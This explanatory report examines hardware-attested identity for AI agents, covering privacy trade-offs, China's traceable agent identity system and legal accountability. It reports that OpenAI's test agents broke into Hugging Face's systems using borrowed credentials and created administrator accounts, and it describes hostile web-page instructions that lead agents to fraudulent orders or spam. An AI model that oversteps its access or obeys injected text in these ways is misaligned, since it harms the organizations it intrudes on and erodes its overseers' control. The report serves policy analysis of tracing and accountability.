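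1id.com is a working beta that covers all five of Drake's tiers. In May 2026 it had a little over 20 test identities, and the related email service had 309 accounts. In October the test registry could create and check identities but not yet carry out the draft's other operations on them. Drake had tried the newest version of the TPM enrolment procedure on only four chips. He operates the registrar, the test registry and a draft governance website, so the separation of powers is written down but not yet practised.

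NVIDIA has gone further with software that controls what agents do. OpenShell, its runtime for agents, denies access by default and checks every action against rules that the agent's model can't influence. According to NVIDIA, it works with open or closed models, in the cloud or on a company's own machines. OpenShell is part of the Open Agent Safety Platform, a reference design that also includes NVIDIA Sentry and BlueField-4, a processor that handles networking and security separately from a server's main chip.

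In September, *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) reported that the platform's hardware monitoring is optional, so a merchant can't assume that an agent running under OpenShell comes with hardware evidence. TRACE, the record format that the Linux Foundation now oversees, is closer to what the merchant needs, but it is at version 0.1.

Standards bodies are moving more slowly. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme entry for a talk on November 10, reports that the concept paper by Booth and colleagues at NIST drew more than 600 formal responses. The entry still describes NIST's demonstration project as "planned". At the IETF, most proposals are individual drafts that may change completely or expire. In April, Drake's draft was intended to become a standard, but it is now labelled experimental.

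Some of this work concerns agents inside a single company. *SCIM Agent Governance Extension* (Kushwaha, 2026) proposes that company directories record an agent's life-cycle stage, how autonomous it is and the dates between which it may operate. An employer could use this record to withdraw an agent's access when a project ended. The merchant would benefit only if the company also stopped the agent from placing orders at the same time.

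### Who might insist on it

Services that could lose the most from one bad transaction have the strongest reason to demand attested identity. Drake suggests that a high-security financial service might accept only the top two tiers, while a public chat service might admit everyone but set different rate limits. He also imagines a regulator that certifies a surgical robot only if its identity can never move to other hardware.

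A single shop would probably lose sales if it refused agents that its competitors accepted. A payment network could avoid this problem by setting one rule for all its merchants. An insurer could offer lower premiums to merchants that asked for evidence. Either could make an optional check a practical requirement without a change in the law.

### Agents on ordinary computers

The effect on people who run agents at home depends on what the merchant asks for. Under Drake's rules, an ordinary PC with a TPM could qualify for the sovereign tier. A Mac would fall into the enclave tier, and 1id.com currently accepts the user's claim that the key is inside Apple's protected hardware. An agent in a simple cloud container might have only a software key. Drake lets such agents enrol for free but recommends limits on bulk registration, and the May version suggested a starting limit of 20 enrolments an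 hour from each internet address.

The system's permanence would also affect home users more than companies. If someone's only enrolled device broke, they would permanently lose control of the agent's identity, because Drake allows no recovery without a second device. A person who bought a used PC might find that the previous owner had already used up its place in the registry.

A merchant who required proof of an agent's model and software would exclude many more people. NVIDIA's confidential mode is a feature of its data-centre GPUs, and a home computer can't pass a check that it is in a trusted data centre. Its owner could still run good safety software, such as the package including OpenShell that NVIDIA offers for its RTX PCs. But the owner controls the machine and could alter that software, so the merchant would have little reason to rely on it. The merchant would then struggle to tell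 an honest person with an unusual setup from a fraudster, and that person might have to rent a cloud server to make an ordinary purchase.

### Who decides who may take part

If many services made such demands, a few companies would gain a great deal of power over who could use agents. Chip makers would decide which devices get certificates, and large cloud providers would vouch for the machines in their data centres. A new chip company would first have to persuade others to recognize its certificates. Drake's May version required manufacturers to publish their root certificates, pass a formal security evaluation and document how they handle keys. These conditions are reasonable, but a startup or an open-hardware project would find them harder to meet than Intel would.

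In April, Drake allowed several registry operators, but by October there could be only one, because a device could otherwise get a separate identity from each. Limiting each device to one identity makes fake identities costly, but it also gives the registry operator a monopoly. Drake's safeguards are public specifications, competing registrars and protected copies of the database that would let a successor take over. They should help if the operator fails or behaves badly, but they depend on a governance authority that doesn't exist yet.

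Control over the software around agents could also become concentrated. Futurum Group's *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane* points out that coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI run unmodified inside OpenShell. If businesses adopted OpenShell as their standard environment, NVIDIA would control the boundary within which its customers' and competitors' agents operate. This is an analyst's forecast, and cloud companies offer rival environments.

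Merchants could limit this power by accepting several kinds of evidence and requiring a hardware-backed identity only for expensive orders. Home users could then still buy most things, although merchants would have to absorb the losses from some small frauds.

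## What attested identity costs in privacy

A merchant that asks for hardware evidence with every expensive order also collects information about machines and people that it may not need. Hiding one kind of information often leaves the other kinds exposed.

| Exposure | What an outsider could learn | Who might want it |
|---|---|---|
| The chip | That one machine placed two different orders | Advertisers and data brokers |
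| The user | Who is behind the agent | Shops, governments, stalkers |
| The agent's records | What the user told the agent, and what it read and bought | Anyone who steals or subpoenas the logs |
| The deployer's trade secrets | Which model and prompt it uses, and how many servers it runs | Competitors |

### Linking one visit to the next

Suppose an honest customer's AI agent asks an online pharmacy about a medicine on Monday, looks up buses from one district on Tuesday and downloads a school's reading list on Wednesday. It signs each request with the same key and never gives a name. Each site alone learns little, but if the three compare records, they can tell from the key that one agent made all the requests.

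If the city has a million residents, and one in 100 takes the medicine, one in 200 lives in the district and one in 50 has a child at the school, about one person fits all three facts (1,000,000 ÷ 100 ÷ 200 ÷ 50 = 1). This calculation assumes the facts are unrelated, and real ones often aren't. But an assistant makes far more than three requests, and a single delivery address would be enough for the sites to identify the person.

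An agent that books one household's appointments or trades one firm's stock reveals whom it works for by what it does. He et al., who give these examples, concede that no identity system can prevent this.

A Chip ID links visits in the same way, but how much it reveals depends on where the chip is. Hundreds of customers may share a server in a data centre, so its ID reveals little about any one of them. A home PC probably serves one household, so its ID reveals more. A measurement can also work as a fingerprint, because someone who adds a line to their assistant's prompt may have a prompt hash that nobody else has.

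If an agent used a different key at each site, the sites couldn't match its visits by key, but a shop that caught a fraudulent agent also couldn't warn other shops by publishing the key. One paper uses the term *accountability surface* for the set of actions that leave a record tied to an agent's identity. A system can create a record for each message, each call to a service or each session, or create none. More frequent records make more actions traceable but also let services link more of an agent's activity.

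### What the records contain

An agent's records can identify its user without containing a name. A conversation may include a letter to the user's landlord or a question about a test result. These details help an investigator understand why the agent acted, so removing them all would make the record much less useful.

Shorter descriptions of an agent raise the same difficulty. Chan and colleagues point out that a system prompt may contain both private facts about the user and something a merchant needs to know, such as an instruction meant to defeat the model's safeguards. They suggest processing such information so that the merchant receives only the relevant part. They also think an ID should include the user's identity only where the stakes are high, for example when a company's AI system controls critical infrastructure, and that perhaps only government authorities should be able to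 see it.

Such limits are hard to enforce after the first disclosure. Anyone who learns a user's identity can pass it on, a data breach can make IDs public, and a legal investigation can give a government access to them. IDs may also remain available long after the agent has stopped. Birkholz and colleagues recommend storing conversation records for 12 months, which would help the defrauded merchant but would also expose a year of conversations to theft.

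### What a competitor could work out

Attestation can also expose deployers' secrets. If a deployer publishes hashes of its approved prompts, a competitor can't read the prompts but can see when they change. The patch levels in AMD's certificates could show an attacker which machines are behind on security updates.

Chip IDs could reveal the size of a deployer's fleet. Suppose a competitor's shop records 100 different Chip IDs from the deployer's agents on Monday and 100 on Tuesday, with 10 appearing on both days. If the deployer assigns orders to servers at random, this overlap suggests that Monday's 100 chips make up about a tenth of the fleet, so the deployer has roughly 1,000 servers.

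### The Pentium III serial number

In January 1999 Intel announced that its next processor, the Pentium III, would have a 96-bit serial number that software could read. Intel said the number would help companies keep track of their computers and make online shopping safer. Privacy groups replied that websites could use it to follow people around the internet. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and others called for a boycott under the slogan "Big Brother Inside", a play on Intel's "Intel Inside" advertisements.

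Intel quickly agreed to have the Pentium III's serial number switched off by default and offered a program to control it. The German computer magazine *c't* then reported that software could switch the number back on. Intel left the number out of the Pentium 4.

The security benefits were doubtful as well. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier pointed out at the time that a website would have to get the number from software on the customer's computer, and that the software could report a false one. Attestation solves this problem because the hardware signs the number it reports. But a number that nobody can fake is also better for tracking people. Today's Chip IDs have caused much less protest, probably because most of the machines that report them are company servers.

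### How a chip can prove itself anonymously

The TPM's designers faced a similar problem, since each TPM has a unique endorsement key. At first they relied on a trusted company to check this key and then certify a new signing key for the machine. Merchants would see only the new key, but the company would know which chip it belonged to and could tell the merchants.

In 2004 the cryptographers Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published **direct anonymous attestation** (DAA), which the Trusted Computing Group had adopted for version 1.2 of the TPM. It lets a chip prove that it belongs to a group of genuine chips without revealing which one it is:

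1. The chip chooses a secret number and uses its endorsement key to prove to an issuer, such as its manufacturer, that it is genuine.
2. The issuer signs the secret number without seeing it. The chip keeps this signature as its credential.
3. When a merchant asks for evidence, the chip creates a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a credential from the issuer. The proof reveals neither the secret nor the credential, and it looks different every time.
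4. The chip uses this proof to vouch for a new attestation key, which can then sign ordinary quotes.

The merchant learns that a genuine chip signed the attestation quote. Even if the merchant and the issuer compare their records, they can't work out which chip it was.

Some services need to recognize a returning machine, for example to limit how many free accounts it can open. For these, the chip calculates a pseudonym:

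**pseudonym = base^secret mod p**

The base is a number derived from the service's name, *p* is a large prime number, and "mod *p*" means the remainder after dividing by *p*. The chip also proves that it used the secret in its credential, so it can't invent a new pseudonym for each visit. Here is an example with *p* = 23:

| | Pseudonym at the pharmacy (base 4) | Pseudonym at the bookshop (base 9) |
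|---|---|---|
| Chip A (secret 7) | 8 | 4 |
| Chip B (secret 3) | 18 | 16 |

The pharmacy sees 8 whenever chip A returns, so it can recognize or block that chip. The bookshop sees 4 for the same chip and can't link it to the pharmacy's 8. With numbers this small, anyone could try every possible secret, but real systems use numbers far too large for that. If a service doesn't need to recognize machines, the chip can use a random base each time, so that even visits to the same service can't be linked.

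Revocation is possible but limited. If a thief extracts chip A's secret and somebody publishes it, the pharmacy can calculate that 4⁷ mod 23 is 8 and refuse that pseudonym. The pharmacy can't do this if the thief keeps the secret private. Intel's later variant, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), handles this case better. A service can list a signature it knows came from a bad chip, and every chip then has to prove that it didn't make that signature. Each proof takes longer as the list grows.

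DAA hides only the chip's identity. An agent that logs into a named account, or signs all its orders with one key of its own, remains just as easy to track.

### Why current defences need the Chip ID

The best defences against forged quotes depend on knowing exactly which chip signed. Ownership endorsements, TEE Anchor and the Proof of Cloud registry all compare a machine's unique identifier with a list, and DAA would hide that identifier.

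Since the 2025 attacks, proof that a quote came from *some* genuine chip has provided much less assurance. A fraudster who extracted the key from one server could forge anonymous quotes that a merchant couldn't tell apart from those of any other chip in the group. If the quote includes a Chip ID, the merchant can see that the fraudster's server isn't on any trusted company's list.

Intel has moved away from anonymous attestation. Its early SGX attestation used EPID, an anonymous signature scheme, but in 2025 it shut down the service that checked EPID quotes. Its current method uses certificates specific to a processor or platform, which let data centres check quotes themselves.

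One compromise is for a chip to prove that it belongs to one cloud company's fleet, instead of the much larger group of all genuine chips. AMD's provider keys come close to this if the cloud company also hides the Chip ID, though the merchant then has to rely on the company to find a compromised machine. Another is for a verifier to see the Chip ID and give the merchant only a verdict, but the verifier could then track the machine across every merchant that used its service.

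The conflict is hardest to settle for a home PC. Its ID reveals more about the user than a cloud server's would, but it is less useful to the merchant because no data centre operator can vouch for the machine.

### China's agent identity layer

Hiding the chip's identity leaves open the question of who should know the user's. The system that He and colleagues described in July 2026 aims to hide an agent's user from every business while still letting the state find them. It ties agents to people through credentials and doesn't measure the hardware, the model or the software. Most of the paper's authors work for institutions involved in the system, and He runs Red Date Technology, which helped to build it and owns part of the joint venture that operates it.

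Three public bodies hold different information about an individual and their agent:

| Body | What it holds | What it doesn't hold |
|---|---|---|
| The Ministry of Public Security's identity service | The person's name and a reference number | Anything about the agent |
| The State Information Center (SIC) | The same reference number, a digital identifier for the person, and the agent's public key and address | The person's name |
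| The China Internet Network Information Center | The agent's address and public key | Any link to a person |

To link an agent, a person goes through these steps:

1. SIC's app sends the person to the ministry's service, which checks their identity, including their face.
2. The ministry sends SIC a confirmation and a reference number, but no name. The number for that person is always the same at SIC and different at every other organization.
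3. SIC issues the person a digital identifier.
4. The person installs a connector program from SIC on the computer that runs the agent. The agent has its own key pair, and SIC issues a credential that ties the public key to the person's identifier.
5. When a service asks for proof, the agent presents a fresh statement that a verified person stands behind it. The service checks the statement and keeps it.

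The reference number limits linking in much the same way as a DAA pseudonym, but the ministry keeps a table that matches the number to a name. For a company's agent, a different body checks the business register instead.

Suppose the fraudulent order came from an agent in this system. The merchant has the agent's statement but can't find out who is behind the agent, so it must persuade a legal authority to act. The authority first orders SIC to hand over the agent's reference number, then orders the ministry to look up the name. Neither agency ever sees both halves of the link between agent and name. He and colleagues call this **split-knowledge binding**.

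### Why the separation is institutional

Laws and official procedures keep the two halves apart, but no mathematical barrier prevents the agencies from combining them, and both agencies belong to the same state. He and colleagues accept that an authority with power over both agencies can identify anyone in the system, and that no technical control would block an improper request. The system also doesn't notify the person identified.

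Oversight is weak for a related reason. Each agency may log its own step, but an inspector would need both halves to reconstruct a whole trace, and the design tries to prevent anyone from having both. The researchers therefore withdraw any claim that every trace is auditable. Elsewhere in the paper, though, they write that their model makes the route for compelling disclosure auditable, a claim that two separate logs can't support.

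The split does protect against a thief or dishonest official with access to only one database, because the ministry holds the names and SIC holds the agent records. Someone with both databases could match every agent to a person at once, because the same reference number appears in each.

SIC can also see that several agents belong to one unnamed person and build a profile of that person's activity. Giving each agent its own reference number would prevent this but make it harder to revoke all of a person's agents together. SIC can block a person's credentials at the formal request of authorized agencies, and services that check those credentials will refuse that person's agents from the next call. The paper leaves open which agencies qualify and how someone could appeal.

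When an agent starts sub-agents that use the same connector, they all use its key pair. If an assistant starts five sub-agents and one of them places a fraudulent order, an investigator could still trace the signature to the right person but couldn't tell which of the six agents made it. A sub-agent with its own connector would need a separate link to the person.

The merchant also can't tell from the credential which model or prompt the agent uses, because the owner runs it on their own computer and could change either while keeping the same key. The merchant would need attestation to find out, but couldn't trace the agent to a person from an attestation quote alone.

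### What has happened since July

The builders planned to launch the system publicly between July and September 2026, and promised to report later on misuse and on how often authorities traced someone. By early December, no public report of a launch was readily available. The system may have started quietly, so the launch wasn't necessarily late.

Other Chinese agent identity projects have progressed publicly. On June 26 China's standards agency announced seven guidance documents on connecting agents, together called GB/Z 185-2026. According to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), the agency wanted to solve problems including weak traceability and identity management. The business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) reported in *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) that organizers had issued more than 2,000 agent identity codes by a meeting in July.

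The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, is running a separate identity network. It opened a centre in Xiamen for trial operation on September 18, after an earlier one in Beijing, according to *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (新华网, 2026), on the website of the state news agency Xinhua. In October the institute invited companies, universities and developers to apply to join, according to the *Securities Times* (证券时报) report *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*. He et al. don't list the institute among the bodies behind their system, and neither news report explains how the two fit together. The same agent in China may end up with several overlapping identities.

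The SIC system depends on the ministry's identity service, which has given 40 million people a digital identity and carried out 280 million identity checks, according to official figures in 管 (2026), *《国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法》实施一周年 筑牢数字屏障守护公民个人身份信息安全*. The service lets people prove who they are to a platform without giving it their name. Using it is officially voluntary, but 25 laws, regulations and policy documents now mention it. Linking an agent is voluntary too, but He and colleagues acknowledge that the pressure to do so will grow as more services require it.

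A technical design that keeps names from businesses can't stop a government from ordering people to publish them. Biometric Update's *China's project to verify real-name digital ID leans into national blockchain ambitions* describes RealDID, an older identity system for people that involves the same ministry and SIC. RealDID arrived as major social media platforms began requiring their most popular accounts to display the real names of their owners or financial backers.

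### Leaving the choice to the user

The European Union's digital identity wallet instead lets people hold their own credentials and decide what to reveal each time. Someone might prove that they are over 18 without giving a name or date of birth. This control protects people better from an overreaching state, but a fraudster could reveal nothing. A person also can't sensibly approve every disclosure by an agent that makes thousands of decisions, so they would probably have to set general rules in advance.

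User-held credentials can still be linkable. EU law forbids issuers to track how people use their digital identity wallets without permission, but the credential formats in the current design contain a fixed signature from the issuer. An issuer that obtained a shop's records could recognize its own signature and identify the customer. Direct anonymous attestation (DAA) avoids this problem because the chip never shows its credential and makes a new proof each time. This comparison comes from people with a stake in a rival system, but a signature that stays the same does have this weakness.

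### Dividing the key

In a *threshold scheme*, nobody can identify a user unless a minimum number of independent parties cooperate. The usual method divides the secret key needed to identify users into shares. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three parties should be able to use it. The system picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. It gives each party one point on the line, at *x* = 1, 2 or 3, where the heights are 10, 13 and 16. Any two points determine the line and therefore its height at *x* = 0, which is the key. A single point doesn't reveal the key, because a line through it could have any height at *x* = 0.

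Real systems use much larger numbers and a kind of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the key. They can also let each party do part of the decryption without anyone reassembling the key. The database would hold only encrypted identities, so a thief who copied all of it would still need enough shares to decrypt them.

He and colleagues concede that threshold schemes resist abuse better than their own. They did not use one because managing and replacing key shares across a country's institutions would be difficult, and legitimate investigations would stall if too many parties were unavailable. The ministry's service also already returned anonymous reference numbers, so a threshold scheme would have meant rebuilding national infrastructure. They add that a state would probably appoint all the parties. That would weaken the protection considerably, although a country could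 give some shares to courts or to organizations outside the government.

### For and against traceable anonymity

Defenders of systems like China's argue that if nobody can trace an agent, its owner can't be held accountable for what it does. They also point out that banks almost everywhere must verify their customers' identities. If some tracing is unavoidable, it seems better to keep names from shops and platforms, which could sell them, profit from them in other ways, or lose them in a breach.

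The banking comparison is more convincing for large transfers than for everyday purchases, which people can still make in cash. It also doesn't justify letting every service demand a traceable agent.

Computer security experts argued in 1997 and again in 2015 that systems built to give governments access to private data create attractive targets for attackers, add complexity and set a precedent for other governments. The design by He and colleagues addresses the first objection reasonably well, because an attacker would need both databases, but it addresses the second only partly. They admit that it doesn't address the third. They also expect pressure to extend tracing from serious crimes to minor offences and routine surveillance.

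Some of the drawbacks affect people the system is supposed to help. A merchant that loses a small sum may never persuade an authority to open a case, and it can't investigate the user on its own. If the merchant blocks the agent, the user can link a new one and return. A fraudster can pay someone else to pass the identity check once, then link any number of agents in that person's name. An honest person whose face the system fails to recognize can't link an agent at all.

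He and colleagues propose choosing between these models by asking whether people have more to fear from businesses or from the state. They consider their own approach defensible only where courts genuinely constrain the authority that does the tracing, and they decline to judge whether China meets that condition. This is candid, but the case for the system depends on that judgement. Published figures on how often authorities traced people, and for what, would help outsiders make it.

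A merchant in another country would have a further problem, because countries have no agreements to recognize each other's agent identities. A valid Chinese credential therefore wouldn't give a foreign court a way to obtain the name. He and colleagues argue that a country with strong legal protections should refuse tracing requests from a country without them, unless the request meets the standards of the country receiving it. They predict that agents will increasingly do business only within groups of countries that trust one another's courts.

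## Whether instance identity makes anyone answerable

If every step of the identification works, the merchant knows which copy of the shopping assistant placed the fraudulent order and what it was running, and a court has the name of the person it acted for. But nobody has yet explained the order or paid for the goods.

Under a widely used definition that the political scientist Mark Bovens gave in 2007, an *actor* is accountable to a *forum* when it has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. For the merchant, the forum might be a court or a card network. An identity can help the forum find the actor, but it can't make the actor explain its conduct or face consequences.

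An agent is poorly suited to be the actor. It can explain the order, but its explanation may not match what caused the order, and there is no obvious way to penalize the agent. The actor therefore has to be a person or an organization, and instance identity is useful if it helps the forum reach the right one.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for computer systems, and all of them apply to agents. So many people contribute to a system that none of them seems responsible. People accept bugs as inevitable. They blame the computer. Software companies claim ownership of their products but disclaim liability for them. A record of which agent acted, with whose model and settings, could lower the first barrier. The others depend much more on law and business practice.

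### What an ID would let people do

A merchant that sells to the public may never have heard of the deployer behind an order. If an attested key signed the order and a registry connects that key to a company, the merchant at least has somebody to send a claim to. The key can also clear people. He et al. argue that nobody can attribute an action to an innocent person whose agent never signed it, although forged quotes can still mislead a merchant.

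An ID would also let a service block one agent without blocking a whole provider. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that recommends films and products to its user and gathers information from search engines, forums and other services. It starts to malfunction, perhaps because of hostile text, and floods the forums with spam. Each service blocks the agent's ID and reports it to the deployer. After several complaints about the same ID, the deployer investigates and may shut down that agent while leaving its others running.

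A service could revoke the agent's API token or block its IP address instead, but the agent could then move to new services. The services could also contact the user, who might not be paying attention. Chan and his co-authors concede that deployers might ignore complaints, and admit they don't know how much harm such an agent would do. They also warn that services might refuse agents whose IDs show traits that merely correlate with fraud, which would shut out some honest users.

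Investigators could use IDs to follow a chain of agents. In the paper's example of scam calls made by sub-agents at several deployers, the investigation would go like this:

1. The telephone service stores each sub-agent's ID with its record of the call.
2. Victims complain to the telephone service, which tells the police.
3. The police find the deployers' names in the IDs and, if necessary, get a warrant for their logs.
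4. The IDs link each sub-agent to the agent that created it, so the police reach the original agent and then its user.

The paper may understate the value of IDs when it concludes that they would only save time compared with tracing internet addresses. An address would probably lead to a deployer's server, not the user's home. If the scam used five deployers, the police might have to compare account records from all five before realizing that one user was behind the calls.

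### Whether only attribution has legal force

He et al. compare four possible bases for agent accountability and conclude that only attribution has legal force.

| Basis | How it works | Why it is or isn't enough for a legal remedy, in their view |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | People can watch what the agent does | A merchant could see the whole purchase and still have no defendant |
| Reputation | The agent has a public track record | A bad record warns the next shop but doesn't repay this one |
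| Prevention | Permissions and isolation block harmful actions | Some harmful actions will get through |
| Attribution | Legal process can reliably trace an action to a definite person or company | The merchant has somebody to sue |

They limit the claim to actions with legal consequences, such as fraud or breach of contract, and regard the other three as useful complements. Attribution depends on linking both the action to an agent and the agent to its principal.

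A court needs a defendant, but a plaintiff can find one without identifying the agent. A customer who slips on a wet floor can sue the shop without knowing which employee mopped it. The cardholder in the merchant's case can get a refund before anyone has identified the agent or the fraudster, because the card network's rules put the loss on the merchant. In both cases, a rule made in advance determines who pays.

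Even with a named defendant, the merchant also usually has to prove that it suffered a loss and that the defendant caused it. In many kinds of case, it must prove that the defendant was at fault too.

If an agent acts without signing anything or presenting a credential, He and colleagues accept that only conventional evidence can connect it to what happened. They also write that a person who never links an agent "is not responsible for it", because linking is when the person knowingly accepts accountability. This makes sense as a description of what their credential records, but as a legal rule it would let a fraudster escape liability by leaving the agent unlinked, and courts would be unlikely to accept it.

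### Penalties need somebody to fall on

A simple model of deterrence says that a fraud isn't worth committing if:

**gain < chance of being caught × penalty**

Suppose the fraudster gains $500 from the order and would face a penalty of $5,000. If investigators catch one fraudster in 20, the expected penalty is $250 and the fraud pays. If better records let them catch one in five, the expected penalty rises to $1,000 and the fraud no longer pays. Attribution could therefore deter people even though it doesn't deter agents.

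The calculation fails if an order can be traced only to the instance. An instance has no money to lose. Shutting it down stops it from placing more orders, but the user can start another copy in seconds. A legislature could require a deposit or insurance for each agent so that the merchant could collect something. That money would still come from a deployer or a user, so they would have the incentive to behave.

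If the fraudster paid a stranger $100 to act as a front and register the agent, the penalty falls on the stranger, who may be unable to pay it. Chan and colleagues add that people could lend their IDs, or use a valid ID to buy something for someone else, as an adult might buy alcohol for a minor. People might hesitate to lend an ID if misuse could damage its reputation, but Chan and colleagues see no easy way to stop them from passing on goods.

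The instance may also be gone before anyone starts asking, though this objection is decisive only when nobody kept the records. A shopping session can end within minutes, and the cardholder may not notice the charge for weeks. By then a court can't question the agent, and a reloaded copy might give a different answer, but a signed order and a stored conversation can outlast the agent that produced them.

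### Finding the agent without finding the fault

Even a perfect trace to one copy of the assistant leaves several possible explanations for the order.

| What went wrong | Who may be at fault | Evidence that would help to show it |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the assistant to use a stolen card | The user | The user's instructions and the payment records |
| The deployer removed a rule requiring the cardholder's approval | The deployer | Hashes of the configuration, and a record of who changed it |
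| The model often ignores that rule | The developer, and perhaps the deployer | Tests, and complaints about many copies |
| A web page contained hostile instructions | The attacker, and perhaps a deployer with weak defences | The page's text in the conversation record |
| A thief signed the order with the assistant's key | The thief, and perhaps whoever protected the key badly | Network logs and the history of the key |

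Instance records are most useful when the problem came from the user's instructions or the hostile web page, because another copy of the same assistant would have had a different conversation. They are less useful when the problem is a flaw in the model. An investigator who examined only one copy might take the flaw for an accident, but comparing a thousand copies could reveal the pattern. The merchant would then want to know which developer's model was running, and the instance would matter only as an example.

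More than one party may be at fault. The attacker wrote the hostile text, but the deployer might have let the assistant spend money without asking the user. Attestation can help establish that the assistant had no rule requiring the user's approval, but a court still has to decide whether a careful company would have included one.

### When ordinary logs and contracts would do

A merchant could get much of the benefit of instance identity from a contract. Suppose the deployer agrees with a payment network to refund every order that its assistants place without the cardholder's consent. The merchant then only has to show that the order came from the deployer, and a signature made with the deployer's ordinary key would normally be enough. The deployer can use its own account records to find the user and try to recover the money. Because it pays for these orders, it also has a reason to prevent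 them.

Holding the deployer liable works when the deployer is known, solvent and within reach of a court. The deployer's logs can identify the user and the session without any special hardware. Even in the scam-call scenario, the police use the IDs to find the deployers, who may then have to search ordinary logs.

Contracts and logs work less well when a task passes between different companies' agents. Kurtz and Krawiecka observe in *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) that when agents pass work and credentials to one another, organizations rarely assign responsibility for the result. If the shopping assistant hands the payment to another company's agent, each company may have a complete log of its own part and blame the other. The companies could assign responsibility by contract in advance, but their agents may choose partners the companies have never dealt with.

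Hardware evidence adds most when the party that keeps the log has a reason to alter it. A small deployer unknown to the merchant might delete an embarrassing session. A measured recorder that sends each record to an outside log would make that harder, particularly if the deployer rented its servers from a company with no interest in the dispute. A committed criminal wouldn't volunteer such evidence, so the merchant could only refuse the order.

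### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on July 16. The company had logged more than 17,000 events and could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible. It had reported the attack to law enforcement but didn't know which model the system used.

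OpenAI made the connection four days later. The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published afterwards.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the intrusion |
| July 17 | OpenAI, one of its customers, asked whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity, which the company didn't yet connect with Hugging Face |
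| July 20 | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and contacted the company again |
| July 21 | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |

The match depended on ordinary evidence. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI computer and an account that the agents had used to store files at a third company. OpenAI had found the same account. This evidence connected the intrusion to OpenAI before anyone outside the company had to identify an agent.

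They also show how a borrowed identity can mislead. The account belonged to a user of the third company whose credential had already been exposed publicly. An investigator who treated the account as proof of identity might have accused that user. A key that couldn't leave its hardware would have been harder to borrow, which supports using hardware-backed identities for accounts that agents can reach.

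The case gives less support to blocking one agent at a time. OpenAI's responders stopped the evaluation and removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created. By July 23 the company had reportedly shut down all work that used the internal model family, except for one little-used version that it found later. On July 25 it stopped training and running the research model involved. Switching off one copy of a model leaves other copies that may behave the same way, so it makes sense to act against the model as a whole.

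### What attested records could have added

Hugging Face would probably not have learned the attacker's identity from a system of agent IDs. Intruders don't usually present valid identification, and these agents were using other people's credentials. A service could refuse every request that lacks an attested ID, but an intruder may bypass that check.

Attested records inside OpenAI might have helped more, because they could have shown outsiders which model and settings each agent had and made later changes to the log detectable. People had reason to want such records. The two companies' first accounts of the intrusion differed materially, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 24, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions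 while the investigation continued.

OpenAI (2026) said in updates to its July announcement that it was working with the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what had happened. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research were assessing the models' behaviour. Outside reviewers can test a company's account against its records. Attestation would give them another way to check that those records were intact, but it wouldn't force the company to hand them over. The check would also have been reliable only if the recorder had stayed out of reach of agents that had gained administrator powers.

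The case that attestation would have saved much time is weaker. OpenAI had its agents' stored files and found the connection the day after a monitoring alert. If it had searched its own network logs for Hugging Face on July 17, it might have found the connection sooner, without new hardware.

The public learned who was responsible because OpenAI came forward, not through a legal trace. *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), from the law firm Clyde & Co, singles out that decision as notable. An operator that wanted to hide might have deleted the files and said nothing. Attested logs would then have helped only if an outside party already held copies or could compel the operator to produce them.

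### A lawsuit with a known defendant

After OpenAI accepted that its models were responsible for the Hugging Face breach, the dispute shifted to what the company owed others. On September 29, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued in a California court, alleging that OpenAI broke the state's computer crime law. The defendants are OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

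LASST is asking for an injunction barring OpenAI from knowingly causing such access again. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) that the law should tie such harms "back to a responsible human" or company. This is close to what He and colleagues mean by attribution, but it concerns legal rules. The factual link from the agents to the company was already public.

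The dispute depends partly on what people at OpenAI knew. LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness." Internal messages, risk assessments and earlier warnings would be relevant to that claim, unlike a hash of an agent's weights. Attested settings could confirm that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, but the company had already said so in July.

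The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, raises a similar problem. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the law would ordinarily prohibit what the agents did if a person had done it, but sees uncertainty because no individual directed them. According to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, law firms have told clients that the Act requires intent, and that no court has decided how to establish intent when an AI program causes an intrusion. An appeals court ruled on August 5 that Amazon was unlikely to win a claim under the Act over Perplexity's agents, but those agents were acting for human users.

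*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) also raises the question for Anthropic, which disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during security tests. As in OpenAI's case, the company itself connected the models to the intrusions.

### What the law requires

Current law mostly places duties on companies and leaves them to decide how to trace their agents. None of the laws discussed below requires companies to identify individual instances or back their records with hardware. Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that governments could make banks ask for an agent's ID before a large transaction.

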